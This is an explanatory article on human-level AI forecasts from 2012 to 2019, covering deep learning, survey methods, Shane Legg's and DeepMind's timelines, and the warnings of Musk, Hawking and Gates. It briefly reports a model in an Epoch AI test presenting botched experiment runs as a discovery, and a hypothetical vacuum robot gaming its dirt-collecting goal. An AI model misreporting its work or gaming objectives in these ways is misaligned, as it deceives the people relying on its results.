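# Forecasts of human-level AI from 2012 to 2019

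## Deep learning from 2012 to 2019 and what counted as a forecast

A forecast of human-level AI is an estimate of when machines will be able to do roughly what people can do with their minds. Such forecasts are as old as the field. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Promises of human-level machines within a few decades soon followed, but they were not met. By the early 2010s, most of the field worked on specific problems, and general AI was "merely a long-term guiding idea" for them, according to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016).

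Between 2012 and 2019, deep learning revived the question of when AI would reach human level. Deep learning trains neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data, so that the system learns for itself which features of the data matter. Company founders, physicists, government advisers and AI researchers gave dates for human-level AI, or said that nobody could give one.

### How a neural network learns

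A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. In a network that names the object in a photograph, the input is a grid of numbers recording the strength of red, green and blue at each point. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds up the results. In a common design, it passes the sum on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. The next layer does the same with the first layer's output, and so on. The last layer produces one score for each possible answer, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

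At the start the weights are random, and the answers are worthless. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run a batch of photographs through the network, using photographs that people have already labelled.
2. Compute the loss, a single number that is high when the network gave the right labels a low probability.
3. Work backwards through the layers to find, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. This is backpropagation.
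4. Move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and *η* is a small step size. The network learns from many such changes over millions of photographs, and nobody programs in what a wheel or an ear looks like. The early layers typically come to respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to textures and parts of objects. Researchers judge the network on photographs outside the training set, because a large network can memorise the ones it was trained on.

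### ImageNet and AlexNet

Most of these ideas were decades old by 2012, but most specialists in computer vision ignored them until a contest changed their minds. The makers of ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled images, ran the contest every year from 2010, using part of the collection. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then tested them on new photographs whose labels the organisers withheld.

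Each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and nothing in the picture showed which of the two the organisers wanted. So they allowed a program five guesses per photograph and counted a miss only if all five were wrong. The top-5 error is the share of photographs missed.

The early winners used features that engineers had designed by hand, such as summaries of the edges in each small patch of an image, with a fairly simple classifier on top. That brought the error to about 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network with eight layers of weights, some 60 million weights in all, which they had trained on graphics processors. Its top-5 error was 15.3%. The runner-up's was 26.2%. (Many accounts give 16.4% for AlexNet,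 as the network came to be called. That is the figure for training on the contest's own data alone; the 15.3% version used extra images.)

According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), AlexNet was the only deep learning entry in the 2012 ImageNet competition, and by 2014 nearly every entry used the method. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winner's error rate as 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human on the same task. Some people called the 2015 result superhuman, which was true only for the task of choosing among a thousand fixed labels.

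The main landmarks up to 2019 were these:

- **2012:** AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest.
- **2013:** DeepMind, a London AI company, shows a network that learns Atari games from the screen image and the score.
- **2014:** Neural networks begin to translate whole sentences about as well as older translation systems.
- **2015:** The winning ImageNet error drops below the human figure.
- **2016:** DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.
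- **2017:** Google researchers publish the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models.
- **2017:** DeepMind's AlphaZero learns chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.
- **2018:** OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT learn from large amounts of plain text first, and adapt to particular language tasks afterwards.
- **2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2, a language model that can write several coherent paragraphs.

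### What "human-level" meant

Every item on that list is a machine doing one kind of task well. None of them shows how far off human-level AI was, partly because the phrase had no fixed meaning. Machines do not acquire human abilities evenly, so a program can beat every living Go player and be unable to read a sentence. Anyone forecasting human-level AI therefore has to choose which tasks count, how many of them a machine must do, which humans to compare it with, and whether to consider cost.

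Müller and Bostrom faced this problem when they surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. They thought "human-level intelligence" was too elusive and likely to put some respondents off. They also avoided "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, because that term was associated with a small group of researchers pursuing general AI directly. They chose a new term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for a machine able to practise most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". One expert still objected that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should perhaps have specified whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people do.

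Later surveys changed the definition but kept the abbreviation. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, required that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They said that this was a harder test and that, other things being equal, surveys with an easier one should produce earlier dates. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave one group of respondents that definition and another group a third definition, which set the threshold at 90% of economically relevant tasks.

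Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, proposed the concept of transformative AI in 2016 to avoid comparisons with the human mind. It is defined only by AI's effects, so a collection of narrow systems that sped up science enormously could qualify even if none of them resembled a person.

| Term | What has to happen | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, in general use | AI can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks a person can | A person's abilities; authors draw the line in different places |
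| AGI, OpenAI's 2018 charter | Highly autonomous systems outperform people at most economically valuable work | Human performance in paid work |
| HLMI, 2012–13 survey | A machine can do most professions | A typical human |
| HLMI, 2016 survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply | Human workers, including their cost |
| HLMI, 2019 survey | Machines together do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better | The median person paid to do the task |
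| Transformative AI | AI changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution | History |

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, which the researchers considered logically similar to asking about HLMI. The forecasts for full automation were more than seventy years later than those for HLMI. People who disagree about "when AI arrives" may therefore agree about the technology but have different events in mind.

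### Reading a forecast in probabilities

The surveys did not ask for a single date. They asked for the years by which the respondent saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that HLMI would exist. In Müller and Bostrom's survey the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Suppose one person had given all three. That person's beliefs would look like this:

- a 10% chance that HLMI arrives by 2022
- a 40% chance that it arrives after 2022 and by 2040
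- a 40% chance that it arrives after 2040 and by 2075
- a 10% chance that it arrives after 2075, or never

This forecaster gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, so "predicts 2040" is a misleading summary. They also gave a 90% chance that it would not arrive by 2022, so the fact that it hadn't arrived by then did not prove the forecast wrong.

One common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. On the question of HLMI by 2022, our forecaster scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Someone who said 50% scores 0.25, and someone who said 90% scores 0.81. But a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because someone who answers 0% every year gets a perfect score of 0 until the year HLMI arrives, when they get the worst possible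 score of 1.

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each respondent's three answers and then averaged the curves. They also asked the question in reverse: how likely was HLMI within a given number of years? The two versions should have produced the same curve but didn't, so survey results depend partly on how questions are phrased. They can also depend on which answers are counted. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 16.5% of respondents answered "never" at the 90% mark, and the published figures exclude those answers. Including them would, if anything, have made the 2075 date later.

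Despite these faults, a forecast of this kind can turn out well or badly. Much of what public figures said about AI in the 2010s was looser, and "decades away" is the standard example. Someone who uses the phrase doesn't specify what is decades away, how many decades they mean, or how sure they are. If a machine that meets somebody's definition of AGI appears in 2030, a person who said "decades away" in 2014 can answer that they meant something more demanding, or that sixteen years is nearly two decades. If no such machine has appeared by 2060, the remark was true, but so was every other vague remark that placed AGI in the far future. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions of AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when people are asked, which suggests that such phrases are often based more on a general feeling than on a calculation.

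By contrast, a recent forecast left little room for argument. It concerned the "time horizon" of AI models, a measure used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors defined this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success, and put it at around 50 minutes for the leading models of early 2025. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative with ten months of the year left. The measurement was still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the new model.

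### AI in December 2026

The older forecasts must now be compared with a field that has advanced far but unevenly. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were rapidly improving at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. The longest time horizon on METR's software tasks had already grown from around 50 minutes in early 2025 to roughly 12 hours in March 2026, the figure Cotra cites. Also in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician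 just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). OpenAI had released a solution to another celebrated problem, Navier–Stokes, in September. Yet when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group, none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a model botched the setup of an experiment, so that 22% of the runs gave no answer, and then presented the failures as a discovery. Epoch had by then dropped a chart-making task that a model could usually do, so the test leans towards work that models still get wrong. People disagree on whether this progress amounts to AGI. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, says "almost", on a definition that covers only intellectual tasks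 done at a computer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that we are now "in the singularity", a claim that Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) rejects in its title. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that projections from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that models can finish, by a factor of 33 when compared with OpenAI's internal data.

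## Shane Legg's 2028 forecast and the founding of DeepMind

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, was forecasting human-level AI for the 2020s, with probabilities attached, well before AlexNet. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, the London company that later built the Atari and Go programs. His central date has hardly changed since then, but it is less clear what the date refers to.

### Where the date came from

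Legg told Patel (2023), in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed the belief around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He took from it the claims that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. If so, algorithms that could use more of both would become increasingly valuable, and people would look harder for them. Each better algorithm would make computers and data more valuable and attract more money. Legg expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a system on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. He expected the advances that would eventually lead to AGI to come then.

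This is a good description of what happened, but Legg gave it in 2023, when the results were already visible. His December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), contains no argument about data. It starts with a graph of the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years, in arithmetic operations per second on a standard test. Legg extended the trend to about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. The 2020 figure was nearly right. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest machine that year, reached about 0.44 × 10¹⁸, and the American Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. Legg concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

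Legg looked to the brain, which he thought resembled "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". Neuroscientists had good evidence that the brain uses reinforcement learning, meaning that it adjusts behaviour according to reward. Legg argued that each such finding narrowed the range of designs a researcher had to search. The cortex was the hard part, and he expected neuroscience to be of little help there for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten years, and named deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, as one candidate. This was roughly the right direction, though today's language models owe little to the neuroscience that encouraged him. Patel pointed out that Legg's 2008 thesis had also suggested testing a machine's intelligence by having it fill in missing words, which is close to how language models learn.

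The post gave 2025 as the single most likely year for "roughly human level AGI", which Legg said had been his prediction for ten years. The average of his probability distribution was later, at 2028, because of the chance he gave to the 2030s. He put 90% on the years 2018 to 2036. (A few weeks before, he had ended a London talk with a slide titled "A vision of the early 2020's", according to Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*.)

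Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, objected to the 90% in the comments. He argued that other people with similar knowledge had very different forecasts, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. Legg replied that few people followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together, and that the ones he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who knew both AI and neuroscience and disagreed strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, was unlikely to help much with AGI. This doesn't really answer Shulman's objection, which was about how sure anybody could be. Disagreement among experts is a reason to spread the probability over more years, even if your own best guess stays the same.

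### Two forecasts from 2011

Legg gave the forecast twice more in 2011, first in an interview with Alexander Kruel. Kruel asked for the years by which there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe. Legg said 2018, 2028 and 2050. AI Impacts, a project that collects AI forecasts, later catalogued Kruel's interviews with 37 experts.

Then, on 31 December, he wrote on his blog that he was keeping his prediction of a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, barring something like a nuclear war. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The waiting time itself has a peak and a long tail to the right, which suits a technology that might take far longer than expected but cannot arrive before today.

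Two numbers fix the whole curve, so it is possible to work out the rest of what Legg was committing himself to. Call the centre of the bell curve *μ* and its variance *σ*². Counting in years from 2011, the mode is 14 and the mean is 17, and the standard formulas are:

- mode = e^(*μ* − *σ*²) = 14
- mean = e^(*μ* + *σ*²/2) = 17

Dividing the second by the first removes *μ* and leaves e^(3*σ*²/2) = 17/14. So *σ*² = (2/3) ln(17/14), or about 0.13, and *σ* is about 0.36. The median is e^*μ*, which is 14 × e^0.13, or 15.9 years, putting it close to 2027. Dividing and multiplying the median by e^(1.28*σ*) gives the 10% and 90% points, about 10 and 25 years.

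| | Interview | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2018 | 2021 |
| 50% chance by | 2028 | 2027 |
| 90% chance by | 2050 | 2036 |
| Chance of arrival by 2018 | 10% | about 1% |
| Chance of arrival after 2050, or never | 10% | under 1% |

The interview forecast and the curve centre on about the same date, but the interview's range from 10% to 90% covers 32 years and the curve's covers only 15. (The interview answers also lie close to a log-normal curve, but one with its mode around 2022 and its mean around 2032.) The narrower forecast is much closer to what Legg had published in 2009, so the interview looks like the exception. The interview forecast is also the better answer to Shulman.

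On either version, the chance of AGI by the end of 2026 was a little over 40%, so its absence so far would not be strong evidence against either forecast. The forecasts differ more in the 2030s, with the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at 90% on the curve but only about 70% in the interview. Both were early for their time, since the median answer in Müller and Bostrom's survey a year or two later was 2040.

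### A company with a twenty-year plan

Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London, where Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer, had taken up neuroscience. In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk on building AGI at the Singularity Summit, a futurist conference in San Francisco. According to Hodson (2019), in *DeepMind and Google*, he really wanted a minute with the investor Peter Thiel, who funded the event. He succeeded, and DeepMind raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel. Hassabis officially founded the company that November with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend from his school days. Its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

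The approach Hassabis described on stage was close to the one in Legg's post. He wanted to build AGI using the brain's general methods of processing information, rather than by writing the rules of thought by hand or copying the brain's wiring. DeepMind concentrated on reinforcement learning and trained its systems on games, because games are self-contained, run quickly and have scores.

It is unclear how much of this was due to Legg's date. Hassabis had plans of his own, and a friend from his Cambridge days told Hodson that at 20 he was already working out what had to be in place before he could go into AI. But DeepMind's timetable roughly matches Legg's 2028 forecast. In Wired's *The Big Interview*, fifteen years after the founding, the interviewer recalled DeepMind as a twenty-year mission, which would run from 2010 to 2030, and Hassabis said that it was "dead on track".

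The expectation is clearest in DeepMind's precautions. Legg had told Kruel that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", and DeepMind hired its first AGI safety researcher in about 2013. Legg told Patel that the researcher would only take the job part-time because he feared it might hurt his career. In the year before Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which an anonymous source described to Hodson. It gave control of any AGI that DeepMind might create to a panel called the Ethics Board, a term the founders would have had little reason to bargain for if they had thought AGI was a century away. According to another source, all three founders sat on the board.

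Google did not disclose the price. The news agency AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cites reports of $400 million to $500 million. The Guardian understood the price to be £400 million (about $650 million at the time), and Hodson gives $600 million.

### The proto-AGI and the games

Legg's New Year post for 2012 included a second prediction, which is easier to check. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. This single system would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learnt rather than programmed in, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

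By the end of 2019, separate systems could do parts of what Legg had predicted. Neural networks recognised objects and speech, and GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs. OpenAI's robot hand could turn the faces of a Rubik's cube using movements it had learnt in simulation, though a conventional program worked out which faces to turn. Nobody had combined these abilities in one system, so the prediction failed as Legg worded it.

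DeepMind came close in May 2022 with Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned images, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It learnt mostly by imitating recordings of more specialised systems. Gato could not process sound and was weak on tasks unlike those in its training, so even it doesn't quite fit the description. A miss of two and a half years on an eight-year forecast is still respectable, and the forecast may have missed because nobody with enough resources had tried very hard to build such a system by 2019.

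Kruel also asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. Legg found the question difficult. He said we would be getting close once a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and carry its understanding from one game to another.

DeepMind met the first half of Legg's milestone early but struggled with the second. Its Atari program learnt dozens of games from the screen, but it learnt each one from scratch. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy a wall, Hodson reports that the trained program would fail if the bat were even slightly higher on the screen. Several current and former researchers at DeepMind and Google doubted that the company could reach AGI this way, because games provide a score to learn from, which is mostly missing in the real world. AlphaGo's victory in 2016 didn't address this objection, since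 Go has a clear winner. SIMA, which DeepMind announced in 2024, came closest to Legg's milestone. It played several commercial 3D games from the screen image, and training on some of them helped it with another that it had never seen.

### What the founders said in public

In 2015 all three founders were much more cautious. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote in *General Purpose Learning Machines* that some people had become too optimistic and were predicting that human-level AI might be just around the corner. "It's not," they wrote, and they expected the remaining problems to take "a generation of talented researchers" with plenty of computing power. If a generation is twenty to thirty years, that means 2035 to 2045. In December 2016 Suleyman gave a more definite estimate, saying that general AI was at least a couple of decades away, according to Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO*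 (2016) (Hassabis, not Suleyman, was the chief executive).

This is hard to reconcile with Legg's blog. "At least a couple of decades" from 2016 means 2036 or later, and his log-normal curve put only a 10% chance on that. The wider interview forecast put it at about 30%. Perhaps the founders disagreed, and "a generation" was vague enough for all of them to sign. They also had reasons to sound cautious. Hodson writes that DeepMind was careful about what it published to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI. Legg recalled on *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022) that fellow researchers had long treated the subject as "lunatic fringe", and that some would roll their eyes and walk away.

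Hassabis's estimates have since moved much closer to Legg's. On the same podcast in 2022, he said he wouldn't be very surprised to see AGI in the next decade or two. By May 2023, he was saying it could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). In the Wired interview, he gave it maybe a 50% chance within five to ten years. Although he was "dead on track" for 2030, he had signed a statement in 2015 that pointed to 2035 at the earliest.

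### Minimal AGI by 2028

Legg's forecast has been steadier, though in 2022 he put the even odds at "2030-ish". In December 2025 he again gave a 50% chance by 2028, in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). This time the forecast was for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Full AGI, covering everything human minds can achieve, including new physical theories and great symphonies, would follow three to six years later.

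He also proposed a test for minimal AGI. First, the system must do at least as well as people typically do on every task in a large set of cognitive tasks for which typical human performance is known. Then a team with full access to the system's internals gets a month or two to find something that people can typically do and the system can't. If the team finds nothing, the system passes.

Whether Legg has saved his date by adding the word "minimal" depends on what he meant in 2011 by "human level AGI", which he did not define. If he meant the full range of human achievement, his forecast has slipped to between 2031 and 2034. But in 2009 he had spoken of "roughly" human level, and he told Kruel that "human level" was a vague term because a machine would no doubt be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. If he meant that looser standard, the bar has gone up, because a system fails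 the 2025 test if it is below typical human performance at anything. Legg gave Patel nearly the same definition in 2023, without the word "minimal".

Part of the trouble is that Legg proposed "artificial general intelligence" as the name of a field of study. He suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel for a book Goertzel was planning. (Neither knew that someone had already used the term in a 1997 paper.) Then people online began asking when AGI would arrive, using the term for a thing that needed a definition rather than for a field. Legg now thinks perhaps he should have supplied one.

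His scale also assumes that AI will gain abilities in an order it has not followed. In December 2025 he listed things models still did badly, such as learning a new job over time or counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram, and he expected research to fix these before AI matched the greatest human feats. Eleven months later, as Williams reported, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a feat that clearly belongs with full AGI on his scale. That same month, Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees.

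## Warnings from Musk, Hawking and Gates in 2014 and 2015

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, was an early investor in DeepMind. In June 2014, five months after Google bought the company, he began warning in public that AI might lead to catastrophe. The physicist Stephen Hawking and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates soon did the same. Journalists often grouped the three men's warnings together, but only one statement gave a number of years, and it was a statement by Musk that he had not meant to publish.

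| Date | Speaker and place | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Musk, on CNBC | None |
| August 2014 | Musk, on Twitter | None |
| October 2014 | Musk, at MIT | None |
| November 2014 | Musk, on Edge.org (deleted) | Five years, "10 years at most" |
| December 2014 | Hawking, to the BBC | None |
| January 2015 | Musk, on Reddit | "Not immediate" |
| January 2015 | Gates, on Reddit | "A few decades" after machines take over many jobs |

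### Musk and the deleted comment

Musk's worry seems to date from 2012, when Hassabis told him that Musk's plan to settle Mars would work only if superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk was speechless and invested in DeepMind soon afterwards, according to a New York Times report that Benzinga cites. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make a profit, and he brought up the Terminator films, in which a military computer tries to wipe out humanity (Fortune, 2017).

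In August 2014, Musk tweeted a recommendation of *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about what happens once machines are smarter than people. He wrote in the same tweet that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (The New York Times, 2018). He also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a more popular book on the same danger, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* In October he told students at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that building it was like "summoning the demon". CSER, a Cambridge research centre that he advised, published the remarks.

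In November 2014, Musk gave a timeframe for the danger in a comment on Edge.org, a website where well-known scientists comment on each other's essays. He was commenting on the newly published Lanier (2014), *The Myth Of AI*, which was partly a response to what he and Hawking had said over the summer. The comment soon disappeared, but readers had saved a copy, and *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, preserves the text. "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," Musk wrote, and then, "10 years at most."

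Musk's spokespeople confirmed that the message was genuine and said he had emailed it to Edge's editor, John Brockman, without intending publication, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. One forum member suspected a hoax because "10 years at most" seemed too overconfident for Musk. Chuck Bednar of the news site redOrbit reported that Musk planned a longer post on the subject. The surviving copies of the message differ slightly. Most have "artificial intelligence (I'm not referring to narrow AI)", while SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has "artificial general intelligence" with the same bracket. In both versions, Musk excludes systems that do one kind of task.

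Musk based the forecast on inside knowledge. He wrote that nobody without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had any idea how fast progress was. But Google had bought the company ten months earlier, so his view as an investor may have been out of date. DeepMind's founders did not share his conclusion, and wrote a few months later that human-level AI was not imminent. Even Legg, who had the most bullish forecasts on record among the founders, had made forecasts in 2011 that imply only about a 30% to 35% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2024.

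Musk probably owed much of his account of the danger to Bostrom, but his timeframes of five and ten years were his own. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), he wrote that Musk's and Hawking's comments seemed to draw heavily on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than leading AI scientists did. Muehlhauser also rejected the idea that AI progress was exponential (Musk had called it "close to exponential"), because most parts of the field had no performance data to plot a curve from.

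When a Reddit user asked him in early January 2015 whether the singularity was hype, he was vaguer: "The timeframe is not immediate, but we should be concerned." This is hard to reconcile with the email unless he didn't consider five years immediate. He may have reconsidered the number, or he may have been more careful when he knew he was speaking in public.

### Hawking and Gates

Hawking gave his best-known warning in a BBC interview in December 2014. The BBC had asked about his new speech system, which Intel had built with help from the keyboard company SwiftKey, and which learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. He answered that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He argued that a machine that matched people would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete.

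Hawking's first-hand experience of AI came mainly from using a word predictor every day. The mathematician I. J. Good had already made Hawking's argument in 1965. Bostrom's book develops it at length, but Hawking probably did not need the book for it. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking: AI could be the end of humanity* mentions that he had published a warning with other scientists in May 2014, before the book came out.

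Hawking gave the BBC no date. The closest he came was in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, where he said that AI could become a real danger in the "not-too-distant future" if it learnt to improve its own design. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, did discuss timing in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He expected full AI within the next few decades and was betting that it would be a force for good.

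Gates answered a question about superintelligence on Reddit in late January 2015. He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which should be good "if we manage it well". He thought the intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern "a few decades after that", and he did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* printed the whole answer. Gates didn't say when the first stage would happen, so the second has no fixed date. If machines had taken over many jobs by 2025, "a few decades after that" would be around the 2050s.

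In the same session he made forecasts that are easier to check. Design News (2015) quoted him as expecting that within ten years computers would be "very good" at vision, speech and translation, and robots would have solved problems like picking fruit or moving a hospital patient. He was right about computers but wrong about robots, since in 2025 people still picked most fresh fruit by hand, and nurses and porters still moved patients.

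Gates had spent decades running a software company with a large research arm, so he was closer to the technology than Hawking was. But on superintelligence he said, "I agree with Elon Musk and some others on this". Musk in turn had been recommending Bostrom, so the three men's warnings were not three fully independent judgements.

### The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter

On 2 January 2015, AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers gathered in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a long weekend. The host was the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit whose founders included the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. All three of DeepMind's founders helped organise the programme.

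Hassabis was among the speakers at a morning session called "Creating human-level AI: how and when?". That afternoon Musk and Bostrom spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and Legg sat on the panel. The organisers kept reporters out and did not let anyone pass on a talk without the speaker's permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), so there is no public record of who predicted what. An explainer that Pressenza carried reports only that most of the AI researchers there guessed that human-level AI would come before 2060, while some experts thought it was centuries away. People attending an AI safety conference are not a random sample, but their guess was close to the 2050 that Muehlhauser quoted as the median answer from the most-cited AI scientists.

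A week later the institute released an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) listed over 70 initial signatories, and the total eventually passed 11,000. They included Musk and Hawking, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning. Oren Etzioni also signed, although he thought the popular fear of AI was mistaken.

The signatories could all support the Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), because it was so mild. They agreed that AI research was "progressing steadily" and that its impact was likely to grow, and they called for research to make sure AI systems "do what we want them to do". The letter gives no dates and doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence. The closest it comes to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls".

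In a longer paper that accompanied the letter and had the same title, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) mostly covered near-term subjects such as unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, and software that meets its specification but still does the wrong thing. (Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to pick up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again.) They also discussed AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, but declined to forecast it. They wrote that researchers' estimates varied widely, and that few would confidently call the chance of success negligible, given the poor record of such predictions. For example, in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

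Musk gave the institute $10 million a few days after the letter came out. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). Researchers anywhere could apply, and most of the money was for technical work, according to CSER (2015). Open Philanthropy added funds because it thought human-level AI was plausible "sometime this century". The institute chose 37 projects, and the news story about the funding was headlined *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. The institute also set aside $1.5 million for a centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, and one of the smaller grants paid $136,000 for a study of keeping AI weapons under human control.

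### Complaints of hysteria

That headline was typical. Business Insider covered Musk's leaked email under the headline *ELON MUSK: Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years*, although he had mentioned neither robots nor killing. After his milder Reddit answer, it changed the headline to *Robots Aren't Going To Kill Us All ... Just Yet*. In March 2015 a writer for Fortune (2015) thought fear of robots and automation might be at its highest since the B movies of the 1950s.

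Other writers objected that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not experts, since none of them was an AI researcher. A contributor who had once briefed Gates on search technology made this point in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). In Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), a journalist welcomed Gates to "the A.I. panic of 2015" and asked people in the field about Musk's claims. None of them expected superintelligence to take people by surprise. Musk had written that the leading AI companies were taking great steps to prevent bad superintelligences from escaping onto the internet, but Vicarious, a start-up he had invested in, was doing no work on superintelligence. DeepMind, which had a safety researcher and an ethics board, fits his description better.

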